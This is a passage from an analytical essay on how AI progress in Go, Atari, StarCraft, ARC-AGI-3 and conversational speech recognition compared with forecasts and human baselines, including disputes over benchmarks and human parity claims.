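He suggested running an older program on a cluster like DeepMind's to separate the effects of hardware and software. Nobody seems to have done so, but a rough estimate from Grace's figures suggests that the extra hardware could explain a good part of AlphaGo's lead, though hardly all of it. Going from 36 CPUs to 1,920 is 5.7 doublings, which at 100 points each would add 570 points, about half of the lead. The true gain would probably be smaller, because returns diminish and Monte Carlo programs lose efficiency when spread across separate machines. The estimate leaves out the cluster's GPUs, which the older programs could not have used without neural networks.

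Rival programs were also improving quickly with neural networks. One or two researchers at Facebook built Darkforest, which gained two or three ranks within months and reached a solid 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. AlphaGo's lead would have been somewhat smaller if measured against these programs instead of Crazy Stone and the older Zen.

Brundage's last adjustment was for data, because AlphaGo had learned from a large set of human games and he thought it might owe much of its strength to them. The self-taught version of 2017 used no human games and was far stronger, which resolved that doubt. It also weakened the hardware argument, because DeepMind ran it on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48.

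Whether all this makes AlphaGo less of a discontinuity depends on what the term is used for. The record score jumped, which would have surprised anyone watching only the scores. A forecaster who also tracked money, staff and machines would have seen a sudden increase in those inputs. According to Issawiki, AlphaGo's strength may also have risen smoothly between versions inside DeepMind and looked abrupt only to outsiders. That smooth progress would have helped only DeepMind's own staff to forecast.

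### Projecting AlphaGo's strength from its hardware

Just before the match with Lee, Brundage made his own projection by plotting AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs instead of against time. DeepMind had tested the different versions at two seconds a move, but AlphaGo would have far longer in the match. He therefore extended the line to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, which gave a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

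The calculation can be reconstructed. AlphaGo had a rating of about 2,890 with eight GPUs and about 3,170 with 280. That is a gain of 280 points over 5.1 doublings of hardware, or 55 per doubling. Going from two seconds to five minutes multiplies the thinking time by 150, which is 7.2 doublings. If each of these also adds 55 points, the rating rises by about 400, to just under 3,600. Brundage's figure was slightly lower.

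He assumed that extra time works like extra hardware and that the returns stay the same at higher levels of skill. He acknowledged that the second assumption might be wrong, and results with older Go programs gave reason to doubt it. If each doubling had added only half as much, AlphaGo's rating would have reached about 3,370, and its expected score against a player rated 3,500 would have been around 32%.

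AlphaGo's 4–1 win corresponds to a lead of 240 points, and DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739. These figures do not confirm the projection, because DeepMind had spent five months improving the program and had moved it to new chips. Brundage had expected such improvements and treated his figure as an estimate of what more thinking time could achieve without them. The projection did correctly indicate that AlphaGo had a good chance against Lee. It was based on a set of tests that DeepMind had run on one program and did not require a long history of scores.

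### The crossing time and a lasting weakness

The first Go program dates from 1968. Grace estimates that programs had passed the level of a human beginner by 1987 at the latest, so they took more than 30 years to cross the human range. Chess programs took 40 to 49 years, by AI Impacts' count. But only 19 months separated AlphaGo's match with Fan, a professional of modest rank, from its match with Ke. A forecaster who waited for programs to reach professional level before fitting a trend line would have had little time to use it.

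Programs that beat the best professionals can still lose to much weaker players. Older programs had a milder form of this problem. People who played them often found a blunder they could provoke again and again. According to computer-go.info, a site that records matches between people and programs, this became harder but still possible with Monte Carlo programs, because their random element makes it difficult to steer them into a known mistake.

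In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for such mistakes in KataGo, a leading open-source program that combines neural networks with tree search. They trained an opposing program solely to beat it. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save its stones.

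People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied it and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games in early 2023, without a computer's help during play. No single Elo rating for KataGo can describe these results, because KataGo would beat top professionals, who would beat Pelrine, who beat KataGo. The 2017 date for superhuman Go therefore applies only to games against opponents who play normally.

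KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 members of the same research group tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

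## Video games: Atari scores, StarCraft and unfamiliar games

Chess and Go programs mostly play a single game, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well the same method would work elsewhere. The Atari test is broader because researchers apply one learning method, with the same settings, to 49 to 57 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Brundage (2018) explains in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that a separate copy of the untrained system is trained on each game, so no single program plays them all.

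Researchers put each result on the human-normalised scale, with a professional games tester who worked for DeepMind as the reference human, and then combine about 50 scores into one number. Suppose a method scores 40%, 80%, 150%, 300% and 8,000% on five games. Its mean is 1,714%, nearly all of it from one game, while its median is 150%. The gap was also large in real results, with a record mean of 877% and a record median of about 150% at the start of 2017. Brundage thought the median more meaningful because a few very high scores can inflate the mean. But a method can fail at some games without lowering its median. If the worst score in the example fell from 40% to zero, the median would still be 150%.

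### The forecast for 2017

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best Atari scores to date and extended them with a straight line and with an exponential curve. He soon guessed that the median score would be around 190–250% by the end of the year, and two new DeepMind results were near the bottom and top of that range. In January 2017 he extended the curve again by eye. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%, which would mean exponential growth.

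How bold the forecast looks depends on the starting point. Brundage later put the 2016 record at about 150% for methods that used the same settings in every game and about 250% for methods that researchers had tuned for each game. To reach the bottom of his range, the median had to double from 150% but grow by only a fifth from 250%.

Late in 2017 DeepMind's Ape-X reached 434%, so both forecasts came true. Ape-X runs many copies of a game at once, and each copy sends its most useful experiences to a central learner. This takes far more computing power and play than earlier methods. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage judge the results, thought the forecasts would have failed if methods had been compared at equal computing power. The best median Brundage could find with resources like those of 2016 was 223%, from Rainbow, a program that combined several recent improvements.

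Rainbow's score was therefore 1.5 times the 2016 record, and Ape-X's was 2.9 times that record. On a log scale, Rainbow accounts for a little over a third of the total growth. Most of the rest required Ape-X's extra machines, though Ape-X also organised its learning differently. Brundage extrapolated from past record scores without mentioning resources, and the forecast succeeded because DeepMind used more of them.

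His forecast of 1,500–4,000% for the mean also came true, helped by somewhat more training data than usual. A forecast for Labyrinth, a set of 3D maze games, came true as well. The best program started the year just below the human baseline, and the median across the 13 tasks that DeepMind had used before rose from 92% to 133.5%.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge broke the trend

Brundage also gave a 70% chance that a program would score over 120% in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017. No program did so reliably. A single training run passed 120% in 2016, but the result did not hold up when researchers changed the settings or the random numbers at the start of training.

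In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple. To earn any points, he must climb down ladders, jump over gaps and a rolling skull, and fetch a key, and one mistake can kill him. Atari programs learned by trial and error from changes in the score. In Breakout, a bat that moves at random soon hits the ball, and the program can learn to repeat what it did just before. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never reaches the key, so the score stays at zero and the program has nothing to learn from, a problem researchers call sparse reward.

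A simplified calculation shows why extra computing power helped so little. If the first reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. With 30 choices, it succeeds about once in a billion. Practising ten times as much would get a program through only about three more choices. Scores in such a game stay near zero until somebody finds a better way to explore, and then they jump. The median was no help in predicting this, since a zero in one game out of 57 hardly affects it.

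Brundage had not extrapolated a trend for Montezuma's Revenge. He thought he had relied too much on a few experts who were optimistic about AI, a mistake he also made with speech recognition. His forecast came true about ten months late, in October 2018, when OpenAI published a method that encourages a program to explore by giving it an extra reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. The program averaged roughly 8,000 points, about 170% of the human score.

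### All 57 games, and how much practice they took

The record median rose to about 1,900% in 2018 with DeepMind's R2D2, but only to about 2,000% in 2019 with MuZero. An exponential curve through the 2016 and 2017 records gives 1,250% for 2018, which is a third too low, and 3,600% for 2019, which is almost 80% too high. Brundage had expected the curve to flatten eventually, because the test allows a fixed amount of time per game.

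Programs had passed the human baseline on the median Atari game by 2016, but none passed it on all 57 games until DeepMind's Agent57 in March 2020. Besides Montezuma's Revenge, the slowest games included Skiing, where missed gates are penalized only at the end of the run. The date at which programs matched humans on Atari is therefore 2016 or earlier if half the games are enough, and 2020 if all are required.

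Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of play to reach that level, or more than 40 years at the console's normal speed. In 2022 another DeepMind team reached it with 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Progress was even faster on an easier target. DeepMind's original DQN practised each game for 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours. In 2021 EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Berkeley, reached a median of 109% on 26 games after two hours of play. That was close to DQN's level, with about 500 times less data.

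Brundage had also forecast this kind of progress, giving a 70% chance that some program would match A3C, a 2016 system, using 5% as much data. He and Bellemare agreed that Rainbow had done so, but they had trouble working out how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames, which meant that Rainbow had needed 7–8% as much and missed the target. After checking other papers, he raised his estimate to about a billion frames, which put Rainbow below 5%.

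All these percentages compare programs with one person's scores. DeepMind set its threshold for "human-level" play at 75% of that tester's score, and by that standard programs reached human level even earlier. World records are far higher than the tester's scores. The 2020 result shows that a program could beat one competent player, who had little practice, at every game, but it doesn't show how the program compares with specialists.

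### Two decades of StarCraft programs

StarCraft is a 1998 strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies at the same time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) estimates that players of the sequel, StarCraft II, have about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, concludes that programs could probably beat beginners from the start and took about 21 years to reach a high professional level. That is roughly half as long as in chess. The starting point is uncertain because it rests on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The estimate also spans two games, since the early programs played the original StarCraft and the later victory was in StarCraft II.

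For most of that time, programmers wrote the important parts of their programs by hand. Some simplified the rules or maps, or let their programs act at superhuman speed, but even then no program came close to professional play, according to DeepMind. Brundage expected deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, to help one of the top three programs in the 2017 StarCraft competition, but the best program that used it finished fourth.

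He also gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018. He did not extrapolate this estimate from a trend. He thought that better learning methods, more hardware and more researchers might be enough, but that the problem might equally need a major breakthrough.

AlphaStar beat its first professional on 12 December 2018, 19 days before the forecast's deadline. According to Korzekwa (2019), *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Dario "TLO" Wünsch lost that match 5–0 while playing Protoss, one of the game's three races but not his speciality. A week later AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss specialists. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, so anyone who scored the forecast on New Year's Day would have marked it wrong.

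Outsiders had little chance of predicting the win. In early November Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the project, told an audience it was still a bit early for the program to play them. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games. DeepMind then set up a league in which hundreds of versions played one another for 14 days, and each version gained up to 200 years of experience. On DeepMind's chart, their estimated rating rose from about 3,000 to nearly 7,000 in those two weeks. Public competition results could not have shown this rise because it happened inside the company.

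### Was the match fair?

StarCraft rewards fast play, which players measure in actions per minute. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 and MaNa 390, and that AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Korzekwa examined what the players were doing at their fastest. In one game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute over five seconds and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where it controlled its units with perfect accuracy. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found nobody who clearly exceeded 400–450 useful actions a minute in combat, and one player won with a combat peak of 215. In every win over MaNa, AlphaStar had a burst of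 almost 500 or more. Korzekwa thought this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, although he found the question harder to settle than many critics did.

AlphaStar could also follow every visible unit on the map at once, while a human player sees one screen and has to move the camera. On 24 January MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera. This was a poor test of how much the camera mattered, because that version had trained for only seven days and MaNa had found a weakness to exploit. In DeepMind's internal games, the camera version was almost as strong as the version that saw the whole map at once.

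DeepMind's second post that year, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes a version that played under stricter conditions. It used a camera, played all three races and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. It played anonymously on the public server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. TLO, who had helped to set the limits, said it felt very fair. But one AlphaStar action can count as three on the game's own counter, so the cap still allowed bursts of up to 792 actions a minute in principle, far above the combat speeds that Korzekwa had measured.

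A rank above 99.8% of active players also means that one in 500 may be better, so DeepMind did not show that AlphaStar could beat the best players without unusual speed and a view of the whole map. The 2018 crossing date therefore applies to a program with those advantages. A 2016 survey of AI experts used a harder test, in which a program sees only the video picture and must beat top players at least half the time. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2021. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties, so its victories did not settle that forecast.

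### Games without instructions

Researchers trained AlphaStar and the Atari programs on the same games they used to test them. Since 2025 researchers have also tested general AI models, such as those behind chatbots, on games without first training them on each one. Pokémon role-playing games became a popular test. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, and that May Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, helped by software that gave it extra information about the map. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. These games are not truly unfamiliar, though, because the models' training data includes internet text about them.

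ARC-AGI-3 is a stricter test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests created by François Chollet, launched it in March 2026. A player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning.

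The score depends on how many actions the player uses. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a completed level earns

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. If the human baseline is 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 25% and one that needs 200 scores 1%. The human figures come from people who were seeing each game for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two participants beat every game, but the organisers had removed or revised games that proved too hard. The forum writer momom2 objected that this selection, together with the squared penalty, guaranteed high human scores and very low scores for AI.

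General models scored near zero at launch, and the best score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's results page. The last column comes from ARC Prize's September post on GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Listed score | Score with ARC Prize's standard software, where separately reported |
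|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |

The last two columns differ because they use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it saves, while the alternative also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. With the alternative harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. OpenAI had found the same effect in July, when keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6's score. With these settings, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game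 in which no leading model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

Other changes to the set-up had similarly large effects. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. Models from the first half of the year then scored about 99% on the public games, while the best verified score on the hidden games was still 7.78%. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.37% at launch, cleared every level, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, but much of the original difficulty probably came from reading the grid and remembering past moves, as well as from working out the rules.

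The human baseline also became easier to match. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, and ARC Prize now uses the upper median of the first-time players. The March score is therefore hard to compare with later ones, but the change cannot explain most of the rise from under 1% to nearly 100%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's jump in July to better reasoning. The model translated puzzles into algebra and solved five games that no model had solved before.

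Specialised agents also improved. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. It won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, on a different set of games.

No one could have used the older curves to predict when any of this would happen. The Atari median measured how well a program played after enormous amounts of practice, and StarCraft forecasts concerned a single game. The decline in how much practice Atari programs needed was a better hint, but those programs still learned each game from scratch, whereas general models bring knowledge from earlier training.

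ARC-AGI-3's own early scores were not much more useful for forecasting. The record rose from 0.37% at launch to 7.78% by 9 July, about 15 weeks later. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2030. Taking square roots first, to undo the squaring in the score, moves that date to June 2027. An exponential curve reaches 100% in early October 2026. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, came within a tenth of a point of 100% on 2 September, a month before the earliest of these dates. The best score with the standard harness was still 81.2% in early December.

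## Speech recognition: falling error rates and disputed human parity

Researchers test a speech recogniser by comparing its transcript of a recording with a reference transcript that people prepared earlier, then calculating the word error rate. People who transcribe the same recording also differ from the reference, so the human baseline is an error rate too. In 2016 and 2017 Microsoft and IBM each measured that baseline on the same telephone calls, and their figures for one half of the test differed by 4.5 percentage points.

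### The NIST curves and the plateau

From the late 1980s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran regular tests of speech recognisers, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) plots the results up to 2006, with one curve for each kind of speech. The first tests used sentences read aloud, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Later ones used larger vocabularies, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations. As systems improved, NIST moved on to harder speech, where error rates started high again, so a forecaster has to extend each curve separately.

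Conversation is hard to transcribe because people hesitate, correct themselves and slur their words. NIST's March 2000 test combined American telephone calls from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. NIST (2000) lists a Cambridge University system as the best single entry, with an error rate of 25.4%. Microsoft and IBM used the same recordings 16 years later.

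Speech recognition error rates were still falling in 2004, although by 2010 progress seemed to have stopped. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) reported that their 2004 system had an error rate of 13.5% on DARPA's progress test and made 22.8% fewer errors than their 2003 system. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (2006) describes a similar gain at IBM, whose 2004 system had an error rate of 16.1% on the 2003 test set, compared with 20.4% for the best system of 2003. These results do not fit the account in Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010), which summarises an essay by Robert Fortner. He wrote that accuracy reached 80% in 2001 and then levelled off, far below the 98% he gave for people.

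The official tests of telephone speech ended soon afterwards. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists the last one in autumn 2004, followed by tests on recorded meetings until 2009. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* reports that Fortner also noted that funding had dried up. The curve for conversational speech therefore had no new official points for several years, which may have made the plateau look longer and flatter than it was.

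The gap left forecasters with very different trends to extrapolate. If the error rate had kept falling by 22.8% a year from 13.5% in 2004, it would have reached 4%, the usual estimate for people, in 2009. If accuracy had really been flat since 2001, extending that trend would never have brought the error rate down to 4%.

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, was close to the second view. Grace reports that in 2012 he thought error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20–50%. The best systems had already gone below 20% on telephone calls by 2004. Moore's range is easier to defend for meetings, where people talk over one another and may sit far from the microphone.

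A new method soon made the claim obsolete. Most recognisers then used one statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another and a second, called a Gaussian mixture, to score how well each slice of audio matched each sound. Huang and colleagues explain that a deep neural network could replace the second model, so developers could keep the rest of their systems. In 2011 a Microsoft team did this and cut the error rate on part of the 2003 test set from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems were fairly simple, and the lower error rate was still above the 16.1% that IBM's elaborate 2004 system had achieved on the whole set.

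*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes how the error rate on Switchboard fell within a few years from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%. On the full mix of calls from 2000, Microsoft's 2016 system averaged about 8.4%, a third of Cambridge's error rate. The rate therefore fell by an average of about 6.5% a year over 16 years.

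### Moore's extrapolation from hours of speech

Moore (2003) had also made a projection that did not use dates. He asked, in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners*, how much recorded speech a recogniser would need to train on to match a person. He took published results for systems that transcribed broadcast news after training on 10 minutes to 140 hours of speech. He plotted their error rates against the logarithm of the hours, and the points lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in data cut the error rate by a similar number of percentage points.

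In one series, the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours of speech to 21.0% with 140 hours, or about 4.3 points for each tenfold increase in hours. At that rate, reaching zero errors would take another 4.8 tenfold increases, for a total of almost 10 million hours. Moore's estimates were 3 to 10 million hours for this set of results and 600,000 to 800,000 hours for a second set.

Moore compared these figures with the amount of speech that people hear. By his rough estimate, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A recogniser would therefore need between 4 and 70 lifetimes of speech to reach zero errors, and if trained on only as much as a ten-year-old has heard, it would still get 10–20% of words wrong. He concluded that collecting more data would not be enough and that researchers needed methods that changed the slope of the line.

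The line was less straight than it looked. In one series from the second set, which used only human-transcribed training speech, the error rate was 33.3% with 1 hour of speech, 20.7% with 33 hours, 19.1% with 67 and 18.0% with 123. The table shows how the answer depends on where the line starts.

| Points used for the line | Fall per tenfold increase in data | Hours needed for zero errors |
|---|---|---|
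| 1 and 123 hours | 7.3 points | 35,000 |
| 33 and 123 hours | 4.7 points | 790,000 |
| 67 and 123 hours | 4.2 points | 2.6 million |

The line is flatter when it starts later, so the returns to data were already shrinking in 2003. An alternative to a straight line is a curve that assumes each tenfold increase in data removes the same share of the remaining errors. Between 33 and 123 hours, errors fell at a rate of about 22% per tenfold increase. For 680,000 hours, the straight line through these two points predicts an error rate of 0.3%, and the constant-share curve predicts about 7%.

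OpenAI trained a recogniser on that much speech in 2022. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts, about two thirds of it in English. OpenAI also trained medium-sized versions on smaller samples of the data and averaged their error rates over 12 English tests:

| Hours of training speech | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
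| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The first doubling of the training data cut the error rate by almost 11 points, but the last step, a 12.5-fold increase, cut it by only one. A larger model might have made better use of the full data, but these results look nothing like a straight-line decline to zero. In 2023 OpenAI trained a new version on 5 million hours, well inside Moore's higher range, and reported 10–20% fewer errors than the previous version. An earlier Whisper model had transcribed four million of those hours, so they were probably less useful than the broadcast recordings in Moore's data.

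The extra data mainly improved performance on unfamiliar recordings. On clear audiobook speech, the large version of Whisper had an error rate of 2.7%, the same as a model trained only on audiobooks. On 13 other English tests, Whisper averaged 12.8% and the audiobook model 29.3%. Moore's line described performance on only one kind of speech, so it could not show this difference.

Moore's advice about methods held up much better than his line. IBM's 2004 system, trained on 2,100 hours of speech, had an error rate of 16.1% on the 2003 test set. In 2017 one of IBM's neural networks, trained on 1,975 hours, had an error rate of 10.2% on the same set, before IBM combined it with other networks and a stronger language model. The complete system reached 5.5% on Switchboard. Moore's line, from 33 hours onwards, gives about 12% for the same amount of training data on broadcast news, which is easier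 than conversation. Systems approached human accuracy on telephone calls with a fifth of the speech that a ten-year-old has heard, although they also learned from large collections of text.

### Two measurements of human error

For years, researchers cited 4% as the human error rate on telephone conversations, a figure from Lippmann (1997). Xiong, Droppo and colleagues looked for its origin in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) and found only a reference to a "personal communication", so they decided to measure human performance themselves at Microsoft.

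Microsoft called its result human parity because its system made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on both sets of test calls. The company already sent dozens of hours of audio to a commercial transcription firm each week, and one week it included the test calls without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each segment from scratch, and a second listened and corrected errors. They worked from the same short, separate segments as the machine, so they could not follow both sides of the conversation.

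IBM doubted the figures for human error and commissioned its own. Its contractor, Appen, chose transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed the calls independently, listening three or four times, and a fourth checked their work. IBM then used the results of the transcriber with the lowest error rate.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
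|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On the Switchboard part of the test, Microsoft's lead of 0.1 percentage points amounted to only about 21 words out of roughly 21,400. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017), by two researchers who worked on Microsoft's system, found no statistically significant difference between the system and the transcribers. This supports a claim that the system matched that transcription service, but not that it did better.

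IBM's comparison with humans also depended on its choice of the best transcriber. Its three transcribers' error rates after checking ranged from 5.1% to 5.6% on Switchboard, so IBM's system, at 5.5%, beat one of them. On CallHome they ranged from 6.8% to 7.8%, and the system did much worse than all three. IBM concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

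Most of the gap between the two human error rates for CallHome came from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers omitted the word "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Stolcke and Droppo also learned that IBM's transcribers could hear the entire conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. They pointed out that using more transcribers, or letting transcribers discuss their disagreements, would lower the human error rate further, so setting a human benchmark requires deciding how much effort counts as normal.

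The choice of human benchmark shifts the date when machines match human accuracy by years. Over both sets of calls, Microsoft's transcribers averaged an error rate of 8.6%, while IBM's best transcriber averaged 6.0%. At the average rate of progress since 2000, machines would need more than five years to go from 8.6% to 6.0%, though they would need less time at the faster pace after 2011.

IBM gave two reasons why its system did so much worse on CallHome than on Switchboard. The first was that nearly all the training data consisted of calls between strangers, and only 15 of its 1,975 hours came from CallHome. The second was a flaw in the Switchboard test. A system could learn the speakers' voices in advance, because 36 of the 40 also appear in the training recordings, some of them in as many as eight conversations.

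Stolcke and Droppo checked how much Microsoft's system had benefited from the overlap between the speakers in its training data and those in the test. Its error rate was 5.9% for the speakers in its training data and 7.5% for the four who were new to it. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, showed almost the same difference, 6.0% against 7.7%, so the four new speakers were probably harder to understand. Four is a small sample, however, and the check doesn't rule out some benefit from the overlap.

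The machine's mistakes also resembled human ones. The machine and the human transcribers both mostly confused or dropped short words such as "and", "it" and "is", and they usually had trouble with the same speakers. At a speech conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which was the human's. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. Unlike the transcribers, the machine often mistook "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, for "uh-huh", which listeners use to tell them to carry on.

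Microsoft's researchers later narrowed their claim. The journal version of their paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, describes the human figure as the error rate of "commercial bulk transcription". In August 2017 Microsoft announced parity again, with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber.

### Mistakes in the answer key

All these figures depend on accurate reference transcripts. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022), a professional linguist checked the Switchboard transcripts. Some words were wrong, but most of the corrections concerned contractions. A conversion script had expanded every contraction in the reference, turning "I'm" into "I am", so one mistake could count as two.

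The team then rescored a newer IBM system that held the record with a published error rate of 4.3%. Its error rate was 4.39% with the original transcripts and the latest official scoring rules. Correcting the transcripts lowered it to 2.72%, so more than a third of the apparent errors came from mistakes in the transcripts. Fairer rules for hesitations and for words like "uh-huh" lowered it further to 2.30%.

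The team also bought transcripts from human services. The two services that labelled the speakers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% on the corrected test, about twice the rate of IBM's system. The best commercial recogniser, from Microsoft, fell between them at 4.5%. Any bias in the corrections probably favoured the human transcribers, because the linguist could consult their transcripts but not the machines'.

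People still did better than the commercial recognisers on the share of transcribed words that were correct. The human transcription services scored 97.3–97.5%, compared with 96.4% for the best commercial recogniser on complete recordings. IBM's research system was ahead on this measure as well, with 98.1%. The measure ignores omitted words, whereas the word error rate counts them as heavily as misheard ones, and people tend to leave out words that add little, such as a stuttered "I".

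The corrected scores are good evidence that a machine had surpassed ordinary professional transcription on Switchboard by 2022, but weaker evidence about conversation in general. IBM's system received calls already cut into segments, it had trained on most of the speakers, and its developers had tuned its settings on the test itself. Errors in the answer key also put a floor under the measured error rate, so the last few points on an old progress curve can mislead. Between 5.9% and 4.3%, errors by the machine and errors by the people who made the test contributed similar amounts to the published scores.

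### What speech researchers expected

Every six years from 1997 to 2021, organisers of a speech recognition workshop asked researchers when various things would happen. One item was that recognition accuracy would equal that of the average human transcriber. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the answers:

| Survey | People who took part | Median year | Years ahead | Answered "never" |
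|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 23 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 27 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 26 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 15 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 0% |

The median forecast moved 15 years later over the 12 years between the first and third surveys. Answers to the other items in the first two surveys also moved about six years later over the six years between them. Researchers seem to have kept predicting that human-level accuracy was about 25 years away. The 1997 results were so gloomy that the participants decided not to publish them, fearing the effect on funding.

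The trend in predicted dates reversed after 2009. In their report on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer (2016) suggested that this was due to Apple's launch of the voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing influence of deep learning. Some 2015 respondents said that companies were already claiming human-level performance on particular tasks.

If Switchboard is the test, machines matched the average transcriber in about 2017. By that standard, the 1997 median was three years late, the 2009 median was 18 years late, and the 2015 median was also far too late. The researchers of 2009 had 12 more years of evidence than those of 1997 but were further off, probably because they were writing at the end of a period of slow progress, just before the method changed. But the question did not name a test, and in 2021, five years after Microsoft's first announcement, participants still chose 2030,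 so most of them must have had harder conditions than Switchboard in mind.

The 2021 survey is weak evidence because only 21 people took part. If 4% of all speech researchers would still answer "never", as in 2015, a random sample of 21 would include none of them about 42% of the time. If the share were still 19%, as in 2009, that would happen only about 1% of the time. The fall in pessimism since 2009 is therefore probably real, but the change since 2015 could easily be chance. People also like round numbers, so the median of 2030 may hide some change in opinion between the last two surveys.

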